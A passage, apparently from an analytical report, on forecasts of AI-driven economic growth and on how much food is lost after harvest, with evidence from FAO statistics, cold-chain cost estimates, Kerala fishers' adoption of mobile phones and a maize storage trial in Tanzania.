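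| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Income in 2060 | 13% above trend | Infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

No economy can have infinite income, so the result means that some limit missing from the model, such as energy, land or construction time, would constrain growth first. The weak links in these simulations are tasks that only people can do. The simulations leave out physical delays, such as the ten years it might take to build a port, so even the fast version is weak evidence about physical friction.

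The fast version starts with growth of 4.2 percent in about 2020, roughly double the rate at which US income per person has grown for 150 years. An economy that started from 2 percent today would presumably reach each milestone later than the fast version does.

For each version, Jones and Tonetti model three outcomes: machines eventually do every task, never do the last 3 percent, or approach full automation without reaching it. In the private-business version, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. If machines improve at their past rate, whether they can ever do the hardest tasks, such as running a kindergarten, therefore has little bearing on growth this century. Growth over that period depends on how quickly machines take over the tasks they can do.

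Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the loop in one number, Φ (phi). Roughly speaking, a 1 percent rise in output pays for research and machines that eventually raise output by another Φ percent. If Φ is below one, each round adds less than the one before, and growth settles at

long-run growth = Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

If Φ is above one, each round adds more than the last and growth explodes. The computer version has a Φ of 2.06. The private-business version has a Φ of 0.95, which implies long-run growth of 19 percent a year, although the economy takes more than a century to approach that rate. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9 percent, and 0.98 would give 49 percent.

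This makes the long-run result very sensitive to capital's eventual share of income, which Φ depends on. Jones and Tonetti put that share at 36 percent, but their formula gives 41 percent with the parameters printed in their draft, and the share was already 42 percent in 2023. At 41 percent, Φ would be 1.13, and growth in the cautious version would eventually explode too. The forecast of slow growth over the next few decades is more robust, because even with a Φ of 2 the explosion takes 40 years.

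Some numbers have changed since the March 2026 draft, which said they might. In slides from May, Jones renamed the fast version "Moore's Law everywhere", after the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, and raised its growth figures. In a July discussion of the paper, Bayesian Investor gives 13 percent growth by 2040 for this version, up from 9.6 percent in March, and a σ of 0.2 instead of 0.3. The slow version's figures hardly changed.

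### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* reports that Jones and the economist Anton Korinek have since joined Anthropic, and that Imas has gone to Google. Several economists in this debate therefore work for companies that sell AI, though their published estimates are mostly lower than those of their colleagues in the laboratories.

In the Anthropic paper, Korinek and colleagues estimate how AI could affect the US economy by the start of 2030 through office, professional, managerial and sales work alone. They multiply the share of tasks that AI can affect by the share of those tasks on which people use it. This gives the share of all work done with AI, and they then apply a productivity gain to that share. They set σ at 0.5.

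| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use of AI on those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Capital compared with no AI | +2.3% | +14% | +56% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The scenarios start from an estimate that, in mid-2026, AI could affect 14 percent of tasks and people used it on a tenth of those, or about 1.4 percent of all work. That share would have to grow more than twentyfold in three and a half years in the extreme scenario and about ninefold in the substantial one. Economic growth in the substantial scenario would reach 5.4 percent, above the 4.7 percent of 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom.

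Higher productivity accounts for less than half of the additional output in the extreme scenario. Most of the rest comes from capital, such as the data centres that do the automated work. In the model, capital is initially worth about 3.5 times annual GDP, so 56 percent more capital requires additional investment of nearly twice annual GDP. Spread over three and a half years, that is more than half of GDP each year, on top of ordinary investment of about a quarter of GDP. Even the substantial scenario needs additional investment of about 14 percent of GDP a year.

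Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they let capital grow faster than five years of saving at historical rates would allow. They defend this by arguing that a world market finances computing equipment and that it can be built in a year or two. Foreign lenders can supply money, but the model doesn't limit how fast people can make the chips, put up the buildings and connect them to electricity. The 15.4 percent is therefore better read as AI's potential effect on growth if construction kept up.

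The workers needed to do the building also become scarce. In the extreme scenario, wages in occupations such as construction and electrical work end up 34 percent higher than they would be without AI, while wages in office occupations end up 11.5 percent lower. Displaced office workers could fill some of the gap, but switching occupations is hard in the model, and by 2030 nearly 18 percent of all office workers are unemployed.

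Automated research, which drives forecasts of explosive growth, contributes almost nothing in the model by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI. Research still needs physical work, and additional research takes decades to have its full effect. The model also leaves out the step in which new ideas automate more tasks, so it could not produce explosive growth with any inputs. Korinek and colleagues call their research effect a likely lower bound. They also leave out robots, which is largely why their forecast stops at 2030.

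They also asked 10,980 US adults about AI's abilities and use. Feeding the median answers into the model gives a result close to the substantial scenario. Opinions varied widely, though. About 30 percent expected AI to save no time on a task that suits it, while 49 percent expected it to cut the time at least in half.

### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas argue that forecasts of double-digit growth rely on five assumptions, all of which must hold:

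- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make. This fails if their money goes to goods that need human company, messy human jobs or scarce physical inputs.
- Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

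Requiring all five seems too strict. In the extreme Anthropic scenario, growth passes 15 percent even though AI is involved in less than a third of all work and research contributes hardly anything. A few years of double-digit growth could come from automating office work quickly and building quickly. Sustaining it for decades would require automating all other work too, because the office work left to automate would run out. Cyberattacks would hold down growth for long only if the damage were repeated, since one bad attack would lower output only once.

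The assumption about spending matters most for physical friction, because it covers everything people want that machines cannot supply cheaply. *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Coyle, 2026) gives the historical case for doubting this assumption. In the mid-nineteenth century, people had to work about three hours to buy an hour of comfortable reading light. By the late twentieth century, they had to work less than half a second. People did not respond by spending their wages on light. Electricity generation is now about 2 percent of UK GDP and printing about 0.5 percent, although the economy could not do without either. Coyle expects AI's share to shrink in the same way while spending moves toward trust, human relationships and handmade things.

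A σ below one implies a shrinking share for AI, and the history supports this, but a shrinking share does not by itself mean slow growth. Robots and better machines might eventually supply the bigger houses people buy with their savings, but if people want more time with a good teacher, the supply grows about as fast as the number of teachers.

### When firms run out of buyers

Growth can also stall because too few people can afford what the machines make. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) describes this possibility in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) working paper. Large-scale automation shifts output from consumption toward investment. Firms invest to sell something later, so a smaller consumer market lowers the return on inventing new machines.

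The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* describes how this could stop automation partway. Firms that look ahead see their market shrinking and decide that automating the next task would be unprofitable. Productivity then stalls even though the technology could do more. The simulations behind the report include two kinds of household that spend different shares of an additional dollar. This matters because automation shifts income from people who live on wages to people who own machines, who usually save more.

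In the extreme Anthropic scenario, Korinek and colleagues find that total labour income in 2030 is only 0.5 percent higher than it would have been without AI, while capital income is 81 percent higher. Wage earners as a group could therefore buy about as much as they would have without AI, and owners, other firms or governments would have to buy almost all of the additional output. The model does not allow for a shortage of buyers.

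In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas works through several models and concludes that output would probably fall only under conditions too extreme to occur. Lost wages could still weaken demand and push growth toward the low end of current forecasts. Imas adds that governments have tools to counteract this, which makes weak demand easier to fix than most bottlenecks. A parliament that wants to send people money can vote to do so within a month, whereas a new port takes years even when everyone agrees on it.

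### History as a guide to the speed of automation

The case for slow growth relies on how quickly machines have replaced people in the past. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have taken over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year in US private business since 1950. People still did 19 percent of tasks in 2023. That share would fall to 5 percent in about 2100 at the same pace, or in about 2055 at the computer industry's pace of 4.2 percent a year.

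Coey objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI. It has a single stock of ideas, so it cannot represent AI research that mainly improves AI. It also has no digital workers, software agents whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce. And it assumes that ideas will keep getting harder to find at the same rate as before, although AI may help scientists search and combine what is already known.

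That last objection has large consequences. Suppose AI made ideas easier to find, so that doubling their stock took four times as much research instead of eight. If nothing else changed, Φ in the private-business version would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode. But growth in the computer version, which has a higher Φ, still takes 40 years to explode, so a change of this size would probably matter more after 2050 than in the next decade. Digital workers could matter sooner, though mainly where the scarce work is done at a desk. Coey concedes that proposing such changes is much easier than building a model with them.

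Bayesian Investor disputes the historical trend itself. Earlier machines each did one job, but for about a decade AI systems have been able to apply what they learn from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from this change. The evaluation group METR has measured a steep rise in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Bayesian Investor expects the same pattern in physical work, and expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever tasks growth requires.

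This reply is persuasive about cognitive work. How fast farmers adopted combine harvesters is weak evidence of how fast a general-purpose system can learn accounting, and Moll and Imas agree that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening. The reply has less support when it extends to physical work. Bayesian Investor cites research on robot dexterity and argues that the remaining work is ordinary hardware engineering plus more data and computing power. That may be right, but the engineering has to produce machines cheap and reliable enough to replace people in millions of workplaces, and a date of 2030 leaves very little time for it.

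Data could be another obstacle. In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), AI learns each task from records of people and machines doing it, so tasks with few records are slow to automate. If the stock of capital is fixed, the share of tasks left to people falls as a power law, so each halving takes longer than the last. The outcome also depends heavily on how much learning carries over from one task to another. If data from a well-recorded core of industries is of little use elsewhere, machines can take over the core quickly while people still do most of the work in the rest of the economy. Bayesian Investor in effect assumes that a great deal carries over, including from computer work to plumbing and electrical work.

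Slow automation does not rule out explosive growth, however. When Farboodi and colleagues allow capital to accumulate in their model, growth explodes in finite time even though the tasks are strong complements. A long tail of human jobs is therefore weaker evidence for permanently slow growth than it appears to be.

The historical rate also reflects both how quickly people invent machines that can do a task and how quickly they put them into use, and AI may affect these two speeds very differently. Jones's slides use self-driving cars as an example. More than 20 years have passed since DARPA, the US defence research agency, held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles, and people still drive nearly all trucks. Much of that time went on developing software that could handle unusual situations on the road, and better AI should make similar development faster in future. The rest went on testing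 vehicles, winning approval and building fleets, and past experience remains the better guide to how long those steps will take.

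## How much food is lost, where, and what destroys it

Food is one of the few goods whose losses statisticians have tried to measure worldwide. About 13.4 percent of the food the world produces is lost between harvest and the shop, according to *Reducing food loss and waste to protect forests and transform agrifood systems* (2026), a release from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimated in 2024 that shops, food services and households wasted 19 percent of the food available to consumers in 2022. That was more than a billion tonnes, according to Farming News' *Targeted investments to combat food loss and waste and generate triple wins*.

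If both percentages applied to the same tonnes, people would eat 0.866 × 0.81, or about 70 percent, of what farmers harvest. The two figures can't be combined exactly, because FAO weights food by its price while UNEP counts tonnes, including peel and bones. Other estimates of total loss and waste are higher. Champions 12.3's *SDG Target 12.3 on Food Loss and Waste* (2025), from a coalition that promotes the UN's target for reducing both, uses 40 percent, which also includes losses during the harvest.

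Losses before the shop vary widely by region and by food, as the figures in FAO's *Indicator 12.3.1* show.

| Share lost between harvest and shop | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| World | 13.0% | 13.3% |
| Northern America and Europe | 9.4% | 10.0% |
| Eastern and South-eastern Asia | 13.8% | 13.9% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 22.1% | 23.0% |
| Fruit and vegetables | 23.2% | 25.4% |
| Meat and animal products | 13.9% | 14.0% |
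| Roots, tubers and oil crops | 12.6% | 12.3% |
| Cereals and pulses | 8.5% | 8.4% |

### How FAO builds the Food Loss Index

These percentages come from the same data as FAO's Food Loss Index, which tracks losses against a base year of 2015. FAO's *SDG indicator metadata* (2024) sets out the method:

1. Each country chooses ten commodities, two from each of five food groups. By default these are the two that were worth most in the base year.
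2. For each commodity, statisticians estimate the share that drops out between the farm and the shop. Losses at successive stages compound. In FAO's invented example, a crop loses 7.3 percent on the farm, 1.5 percent in transport, 7.7 percent in storage and 3.5 percent in processing. That leaves 81.3 percent, so the loss is 18.7 percent.
3. They average the ten losses, giving each commodity a weight equal to the value of its production in the base year.
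4. They divide the average by its value in the base year and multiply by 100.

As a formula, where Σ means adding up over the ten commodities,

index = 100 × Σ(loss now × base-year quantity × base-year price) ÷ Σ(base-year loss × base-year quantity × base-year price)

Suppose a country grows $60 million of wheat, of which it loses 5 percent, and $40 million of tomatoes, of which it loses 20 percent. Its average loss is 11 percent. If growers cut the tomato loss to 15 percent, the average falls to 9 percent and the index falls from 100 to 82. If instead the loss rate for each crop stays the same and farmers switch $20 million of production from wheat to tomatoes, the average loss rises to 14 percent, but the index stays at 100 because its weights are fixed. A shift toward fresh food, which usually comes with rising incomes, therefore leaves the index unchanged.

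The index also leaves out crops outside the ten and any loss of quality, such as tomatoes that go soft and sell for half the price. FAO excludes harvest losses too, so that countries can be compared. That is a large omission, since FAO's *State of Food and Agriculture* report for 2019 found that its case studies identified harvesting as a critical stage more often than any other.

A more basic problem is that few countries measure their losses. In 2016, 23 of 185 countries reported a loss for at least one commodity, and in 2019 only 12 did. Governments had reported just 7 percent of the loss rates in FAO's food balance database, and FAO estimated the rest. In Agroberichten Buitenland's *Tomatoes on the ground* (2026), FAO statistician Carola Fabi explains that FAO had to build a model to produce a world total. An algorithm picks the most useful predictors from more than 200 variables, and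 a regression uses them to estimate the missing losses. Where there is no information on a crop in a country, the model uses a worldwide estimate for a group of commodities. As of July 2025, UNEP's *SDG Indicator 12.3.1* listed no country-level data for the index.

Survey answers can also be badly wrong. *Optimizing the Formulation of Questions on Food Losses in National Agricultural Surveys* (Candia Calderon, Mayienga and colleagues, 2026) describes two surveys in Malawi. Only 6 percent of households reported losing maize when interviewers asked a single question about losses, compared with 36 percent when they asked separately about each activity and type of loss. For groundnuts, the share rose from 4 to 47 percent.

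### A decade without apparent progress

FAO reports that the world has made no apparent progress in reducing food losses since 2015. Phones, cheap sensors and machine learning spread widely during that time, but the flat figures are weak evidence either way about whether information does much to save food.

FAO attributes the rise from 13.0 to 13.3 percent mainly to revised data and considers it within the model's normal variation. A substantial success in cutting losses could change the figure by as little as that. If advice by phone had cut losses by a tenth on farms that grow a fifth of the world's food, the world estimate would have fallen by 0.26 percentage points, and only if somebody had surveyed those farms or the model's predictors happened to reflect the change. The estimates for sub-Saharan Africa show how large the uncertainty can be. For 2023, Candia Calderon and colleagues at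 FAO put the region's losses at 20.5 percent, while FAO's data portal gives 23.0 percent, a difference nearly three times the rise the portal shows for the region since 2015.

Even perfect measurements would not identify the cause, because better information could have saved food while hotter weather or longer journeys to growing cities destroyed more of it. Owning a phone also does not guarantee useful advice through it, and the most capable AI systems arrived after most of this period had passed.

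Two countries with better data did make progress. India is the only country to have run three national surveys of losses along the whole supply chain. Its surveyors weighed what growers lost from sampled trees and from plots five metres square, and interviewed growers and traders. *Food Loss Index for India for inclusion of the SDG indicator 12.3.1* (Ahmad, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) puts losses on ten main commodities at 4.72 percent in 2005 and 3.68 percent in 2022, a drop of more than a fifth. Japan cut its food loss and waste by 52 percent between 2000 and 2022, according to Champions 12.3. Its measures included company reporting, later expiry dates and the sale of misshapen produce, which are mostly changes in information and rules. Neither country ran an experiment, so nobody knows how much each measure contributed.

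### What destroys food

Fruit and vegetables keep respiring after harvest, which uses up their sugars and gives off heat. In a tightly packed crate, the heat builds up and speeds respiration further. The produce also dries out, and leafy vegetables become too limp to sell after losing a few percent of their weight in water.

Moulds and bacteria cause much of the visible damage. They need moisture and usually a way into the food, and bruising provides both. A blow breaks cells open, releasing juice and letting enzymes brown the flesh, and a split skin lets in spores. A tomato squashed at the bottom of a truck may therefore look fine on arrival and rot two days later.

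Grain keeps longer than fruit because it is dry. Below about 13 percent moisture, most moulds cannot grow and the seeds barely respire, which helps explain why the world loses a much smaller share of its cereals than of its fruit. Insects are the main threat to dry grain in warm countries. A female maize weevil can lay a few hundred eggs, and her offspring begin breeding about five weeks later. Farmers can stop the weevils by sealing the grain in an airtight bag, where the insects use up the oxygen and die.

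Warmth speeds up nearly all of these processes. Food scientists describe the effect with a number called Q₁₀, the factor by which decay speeds up when the temperature rises by 10°C. For fresh produce it is typically between two and three. If a crop lasts L₀ days at 0°C, its life at a temperature T is

life at T = L₀ ÷ Q₁₀^(T/10)

Take broccoli that keeps for three weeks at 0°C, with a Q₁₀ of 2.5. At 20°C it lasts 21 ÷ 2.5², or 3.4 days.

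| Temperature | Life of the broccoli | Share of its life used up by one day's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0°C | 21 days | 5% |
| 10°C | 8.4 days | 12% |
| 20°C | 3.4 days | 30% |
| 30°C | 1.3 days | 74% |

The last column helps show what better decisions can do. A phone call that gets the truck there a day earlier saves three quarters of the broccoli's life in 30°C heat, but only a twentieth of it in a cold store. Good scheduling and refrigeration can partly replace each other, so information about deliveries is worth most to growers who can't keep their crop cool. But if the market is two days away at 30°C, the broccoli will spoil on the way however well the trader plans the trip.

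How much cooling helps depends on the crop. Broccoli can be stored just above freezing, where it decays about 16 times more slowly than at 30°C. Tomatoes cannot be stored that cold, and at 12.5°C they decay only about five times more slowly than at 30°C. Both figures use the same Q₁₀, the factor by which decay speeds up with each 10°C rise.

Warmth does even more harm to milk, because bacteria multiply in it. Suppose they double every half hour at 30°C and every eight hours at 4°C. After a ten-hour night, one bacterium has become about a million in the warm milk and two or three in the cold milk. But India loses only 0.87 percent of its milk, a smaller share than it loses of its cereals, according to figures the agriculture minister gave parliament (Rajya Sabha, 2023). Small field tests that Ahmad and colleagues describe found losses of 5.4 percent in part of Nepal and 13.6 percent in part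 of Zambia. The most likely reason for India's low figure is that dairies collect milk from villages twice a day and chill it nearby. The more perishable a food is, the faster people must act to save it, and how much they lose depends on whether they can act that fast.

### Cold chains and their cost

A cold chain is a series of refrigerated rooms and vehicles that keeps food cool from the field to the kitchen. It usually starts with precooling, in which cold air or water removes the heat the crop carries from the field. The crop then moves through a cold store, a refrigerated truck, a chilled shelf and a household refrigerator. A gap anywhere can undo much of the benefit. By the figures above, one day on a 20°C loading dock uses up as much of the broccoli's storage life as six days at 0°C.

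The electricity needed to cool vegetables costs little. Cooling a tonne by one degree means removing about 4 megajoules of heat, so going from 30°C to 0°C means removing 120 megajoules, or 33 kilowatt-hours. A refrigerator can move about three units of heat with one unit of electricity, so this takes 11 kilowatt-hours, which cost less than $2 at 15 cents each. Keeping a small storage room cold takes additional electricity each day, because heat leaks in through the walls and door. If a room for three tonnes uses 10 kilowatt-hours a day, that adds about 50 cents per tonne per day.

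The equipment costs much more. Suppose the three-tonne room costs $30,000 and the owner pays for it over ten years at 10 percent interest, or about $4,900 a year. If the room is full every day of the year, the equipment costs $4.50 per tonne per day, or $13 per tonne for a three-day stay. If growers fill it only during a 60-day harvest, the same stay costs $81 per tonne.

If the vegetables sell for $300 a tonne and the cold room saves 15 percent of them, it saves $45 for every tonne stored. A room that is full all year then pays for itself easily, while a seasonal one loses money. Vegetables that rot for lack of a cold room are therefore an equipment loss where the room would be full all year and a chosen loss where it would be used only seasonally.

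At 30 percent interest, the payments roughly double. FAO's 2019 report names lack of credit as one reason smallholders don't make investments that would reduce losses. Better planning could help by filling the room with other crops outside the main harvest, so better information can make it cheaper to prevent some of the losses caused by a lack of equipment. Where the power supply is unreliable, the owner also needs batteries or a generator. Trucks and roads are an additional cost.

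### What the gap between rich and poor regions shows

Refrigeration, paved roads and reliable electricity are common in rich regions, so comparing regions gives a first estimate of how much food they could save. If every region lost 10.0 percent of its food, as Northern America and Europe did in 2023, the world's losses would fall by 3.3 percentage points, or a quarter, and about 4 percent more food would reach shops from the same harvests. In sub-Saharan Africa, losses would fall by 13 points, or more than half, and 17 percent more food would reach shops.

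Equipment explains only part of the gap. Rich regions also have better weather forecasts, larger farms, more credit and more enforceable contracts, and they grow different crops. But more equipment might also prevent some of the 10 percent that rich regions still lose, which the comparison leaves out.

The gap itself is less certain than it looks. Our World in Data's *Share of food lost in post-harvest processes by region* shows FAO's earlier estimates, in which Northern America and Europe lost 15.7 percent and sub-Saharan Africa 14 percent. Gustafson (2019), in *FAO SOFA report 2019*, also puts the figure for Northern America and Europe at over 15 percent. With those numbers, the same calculation would imply that Africa had nothing to gain from reaching the average of the rich regions. Losses in the two regions are unlikely to have changed places within a few years, so most of the change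 in the estimates must come from new data and methods. The gap could also be circular, because if the model's predictors include income or electricity supply, it will produce a gap between rich and poor countries even where nobody has measured losses.

Those earlier estimates put losses in Central and South Asia at 20.7 percent, the highest of any region. But surveys in India, which grows most of that region's food, found losses of about 4 to 5 percent. The two figures can hardly both be right. India's is also less than half the modelled figure for Northern America and Europe, which have far more cold stores per person. Surveys may miss losses, as the ones in Malawi did, but India's surveyors weighed the produce as well as asking about it.

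So estimates of how much food is lost for lack of equipment vary widely. A reasonable central guess is that poorer regions could prevent a quarter of the world's losses before the shop by acquiring the equipment and practices of rich ones. Sub-Saharan Africa could plausibly prevent more than half of its own. Better evidence has to come from individual crops and routes. Studies of fruit and vegetables in sub-Saharan Africa that FAO reviewed in 2019 found on-farm losses of 0 to 50 percent, so a cold store that prevents large losses in one district might prevent almost none in the next.

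### Is the remaining 10 percent a floor or a choice?

Physical limits can explain very little of the food that rich regions lose. Broccoli respires unusually fast, but it loses only about half a percent of its weight a day this way at 20°C, and less than a tenth of that near freezing. A well-cooled crop that people eat within a week or two therefore loses well under 1 percent to respiration. India's figure, less than 4 percent of main commodities in a large, hot country, also suggests that no country has to lose 10 percent for physical reasons.

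Candia Calderon and colleagues cite a study that put minimum losses at between 2 and 20.7 percent, depending on the type of food. They add that recent surveys have found much lower losses, but suspect that these surveys underestimate them. Alternatively, the supposed minimums may describe good current practice, which people can improve on, rather than a biological limit.

Much of the 10 percent is probably lost by choice. FAO's 2019 report assumes that businesses reduce losses only when the benefit outweighs the cost. In a country with high wages and cheap food, it may be cheaper for a packer to throw out a whole crate of lettuce than to pay someone to pick out the bad heads. Some losses also come from useful precautions. Stocks held against a shortage sometimes spoil, and food safety means throwing out anything that might make people ill. Cheap sorting robots could make the lettuce worth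 saving, but they would not remove the reasons for keeping spare stocks.

Buyers' standards are harder to classify. A supermarket may reject crooked carrots because customers leave them on the shelf, because it has never tried selling them, or because a contract or regulation forbids it. Nobody has divided the 10 percent among these causes, and the national totals don't include the information needed to do so.

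### The United States since the 1960s

The United States has the longest record of how better equipment affects food losses. US manufacturers made only 5,000 mechanical refrigerators in 1921. Refrigeration later spread to packing houses, trucks, shops and nearly every home, while motorways and computers made deliveries faster and easier to plan. Yet the share of US food lost before reaching consumers has stayed roughly stable since the 1960s, according to FAO's balance sheets, which compare each country's food supply with its uses.

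Where Americans lose food has changed, however. Estimates from 1943 and 2015 show that farmers and processors now lose a smaller share of dairy products, eggs, fruit, green vegetables and grain. Shops waste somewhat more of every food group, and households waste much more. Farmers and processors have not reduced their losses of meat and potatoes, perhaps because factories now do much of the trimming and peeling that people once did at home.

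This evidence is imperfect because the 1943 and 2015 estimates use different methods. Some of the stability is also artificial, because statisticians often apply a fixed loss percentage to every year. The US Department of Agriculture's series, for instance, holds household waste rates constant over time for nearly all foods, so it could not have shown a change in people's habits.

Still, the shift toward shops and homes fits the changes in prices and incomes. Eleven of 14 major food commodities were 67 to 87 percent cheaper in real terms in 2017 than in 1900. As food became cheaper and people's time more valuable, saving leftovers became less worthwhile. A household that throws away half a lettuce may be better off than one that could never buy a fresh lettuce in winter because it spoiled before reaching the shop, even if both count as food loss. If poorer countries follow the same path,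 new cold stores will bring more food to their shops, but households will throw some of it away.

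## Field tests of information against equipment on farms and in fish markets

National figures cannot separate losses caused by poor decisions from losses caused by missing equipment, because countries usually acquire telephones, cold stores and paved roads together. Field tests separate them better when some people receive only information and others also receive equipment. The best evidence is on sardines in Kerala, which people have to eat on the day of the catch, and on maize, which keeps for months if protected from insects.

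### Mobile phones on the Kerala coast

Jensen (2007), in *The Digital Provide*, studied sardine fishing in northern Kerala, India, while mobile phone coverage was spreading. Every Tuesday from September 1996 to May 2001, surveyors asked 300 crews at 15 beach markets what they had caught, where they had sold it and at what price. Before coverage arrived, crews sold almost everything on their home beach. Most markets opened only from five to eight in the morning, so a crew that chose the wrong beach had no time to try another, and storing fish overnight cost too much.

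These were the conditions just before closing time along 32 km of the coast on 14 January 1997, two weeks before coverage began around the city of Kozhikode.

| Market, north to south | Distance from Badagara | Price per kg | Buyers left without enough fish | Crews that dumped their catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chombala | 7 km | 9.9 rupees | 15 | 0 |
| Badagara | | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Quilandi | 15 km | 9.8 rupees | 12 | 0 |
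| Puthiyangadi | 25 km | 0 | 0 | 6 |

One day, eleven crews at Badagara found no buyers and threw their sardines into the sea, while 27 buyers within 15 km were about to go home without fish. The average boat carried 381 kg that day, so the eleven probably dumped about four tonnes. Fuel for a 15 km trip cost about 205 rupees ($6). Jensen calculates that a boat landing at Badagara gave up as much as 3,400 rupees ($94) in profit. If all eleven had gone to Chombala, the price there would have fallen, but people would have eaten the fish.

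Sailing to another beach on a hunch was a poor bet. Jensen models two towns, each equally likely to have good or poor fishing on a given day, with low prices where the fishing is good. A crew with a large catch suspects that its neighbours have done well too, and puts the chance of a local glut at c. Switching beaches pays if there is a glut at home and a shortage at the other beach, but loses just as much in the reverse case. With a catch of x kilograms, a price gap of p per kilogram and a trip cost of t,

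expected gain from guessing = (c − ½) × x × p − t

expected gain with a phone = (c ÷ 2) × (x × p − t)

The second formula gives a higher value because a crew with a phone makes the trip only when the price is higher at the other beach. With a catch of 381 kg, a trip cost of 205 rupees, a price gap of 5 rupees per kg and a 60 percent chance of a glut at home, a crew that guesses loses about 15 rupees on average, while a crew with a phone gains 510 rupees before the cost of the phone.

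Phone companies extended coverage along the coast in three steps, so at each step Jensen could compare the area that gained coverage with the two where coverage had not changed. The table compares the periods just before and just after coverage reached each area. Price variation is the standard deviation of prices across five neighbouring markets, as a share of the average price.

| Area around | Coverage began | Price variation before | Price variation after | Crews unable to sell before | Crews unable to sell after |
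|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kozhikode | January 1997 | 68% | 14% | 8% | 0% |
| Kannur | July 1998 | 55% | 12% | 4% | 0% |
| Kasaragod | May 2000 | 54% | 14% | 6% | 0% |

Before any of the three areas had phones, price variation was 60 to 70 percent in each, and 5 to 8 percent of crews failed to sell their catch on an average day. Once an area had coverage, about a third of its crews began selling away from their home beach. Profits rose by about 8 percent, and shop prices for sardines fell by 4 percent. Crews without phones also earned more, because boats with phones took their fish elsewhere when the local catch was large.

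The rollout was not randomised, since the companies started with the largest city, and it covered only three areas. But prices converged within weeks of coverage arriving in each area and at no other time, and the size of the catch did not change. This is strong evidence that phones caused the improvements, because any other explanation would have to account for sudden changes on three separate dates.

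The reduction in waste was a one-time gain. No unsold catch remained on these beaches, so better advice could not have reduced waste further. Price differences also had little further to fall. Before phones arrived, more than half of the price gaps between neighbouring markets exceeded the cost of sailing between them, compared with only 3 to 8 percent afterwards.

Getting the information also required some equipment. Crews learned to use the phones within months, but coverage took more than three years to spread along about 180 km of coast because the network was expensive and the companies were unsure of demand. Handsets initially cost as much as $100, though Jensen estimates that a typical one paid for itself in under two months.

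### What the crews already had

The phones could end the waste because almost everything else was already in place:

- Crews had engines and could afford the fuel to reach another beach. Their daily costs rose by 72 rupees on average, for phone use and extra travel.
- Buyers were already waiting at the neighbouring markets.
- Catches differed along the coast, so a glut on one beach often coincided with a shortage on the next. A phone would not have helped if every beach had been full.
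- Crews and buyers kept the deals they made by phone, since breaking one would have damaged their reputations.
- Crews said they were free to sell to anyone, with no lender or group of buyers forcing them to use a particular market.

If a crew at Badagara had owed its catch to a local moneylender, it could have used the price at Chombala only to work out how much the debt was costing it. Jensen also expects smaller gains for goods that keep, such as grain, because a seller who misses one market can try another later.

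Srinivasan and Burrell (2015), in *On the Importance of Price Information to Fishers and to Economists*, dispute the claim that crews were free to sell to anyone. They spent three months in Kerala in 2012 and conducted 80 formal interviews. Their main northern site was Chaliyam, the southernmost of Jensen's 15 markets. Crews there sold through auctioneers, many of whom had invested in the boats and earned a commission on the catch. To learn the price, a crew usually phoned its own auctioneer rather than a list of buyers. Some loans obliged crews to sell to the lender, and buyers sometimes colluded to keep prices down.

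Prices mattered most to the owners of ring-seine boats, which surround whole shoals with a net. These boats had crews of 45 to 50 and up to four carrier boats, each holding 4 to 6 tonnes, so even a small price difference could justify a longer trip. Their owners chose investors at several beaches to have an auctioneer at each. A gillnet boat carried four or five people and typically brought home 400 to 500 kg. Its crew usually preferred to sell quickly at a familiar beach and go home to rest. One owner had sold at other beaches only five or six times in the past year, and only because the boat had been fishing elsewhere.

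This seems to contradict Jensen's finding that a third of crews sold away from home, since the average boat in January 1997 carried nearly as much as a gillnet boat. But the two sets of observations are more than ten years apart, and Jensen reports that better roads later let traders move more fish by land, which gave boats less reason to switch beaches. Small boats can also benefit from steadier prices while still selling at home, as crews without phones did in the original study. Srinivasan and Burrell found no reason to reject Jensen's main result, and people in the trade told them that crews did use phones to decide where to land.

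Their history of the industry gives a stronger reason to attribute less to the phones. Middlemen used to lend money to boat owners and then take the catch at whatever price they chose. From the 1980s, fishers' societies began offering loans and hiring auctioneers to get crews a better price. By the time the phones arrived, the societies had removed some of the institutional friction, so crews were freer to act on price information.

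Souter (2017), in *Whatever happened to the price of fish?*, finds Jensen's analysis convincing but too specific to its setting to support general claims about phones and farmers. In south Kerala, for example, later researchers found that fishers preferred to call intermediaries they knew instead of comparing markets themselves. Jensen's finding that phones ended unsold catches in northern Kerala still stands, but it gives little reason to expect a price service to do the same where sellers depend on one buyer for credit.

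### Training and airtight bags in Tanzania

A trial with maize farmers in eastern Tanzania compared information with equipment more directly. Chegere, Eggert and Söderbom (2019), in *The Effects of Storage Technology and Training on Post-Harvest Losses*, recruited 20 households in each of 21 villages and randomly assigned the villages to three groups. In six villages, farmers took a course of almost two hours on harvesting, drying, shelling and storing maize. In another six, they took the same course and received about 12 airtight bags per household, with instructions for using them. Each bag held 100 kg and cost about $2. Farmers in the other nine villages received neither the course nor the bags.

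| | No help | Course only | Course and bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 180 | 120 | 120 |
| Stored maize lost | 9.3% | 6.5% | 2.6% |
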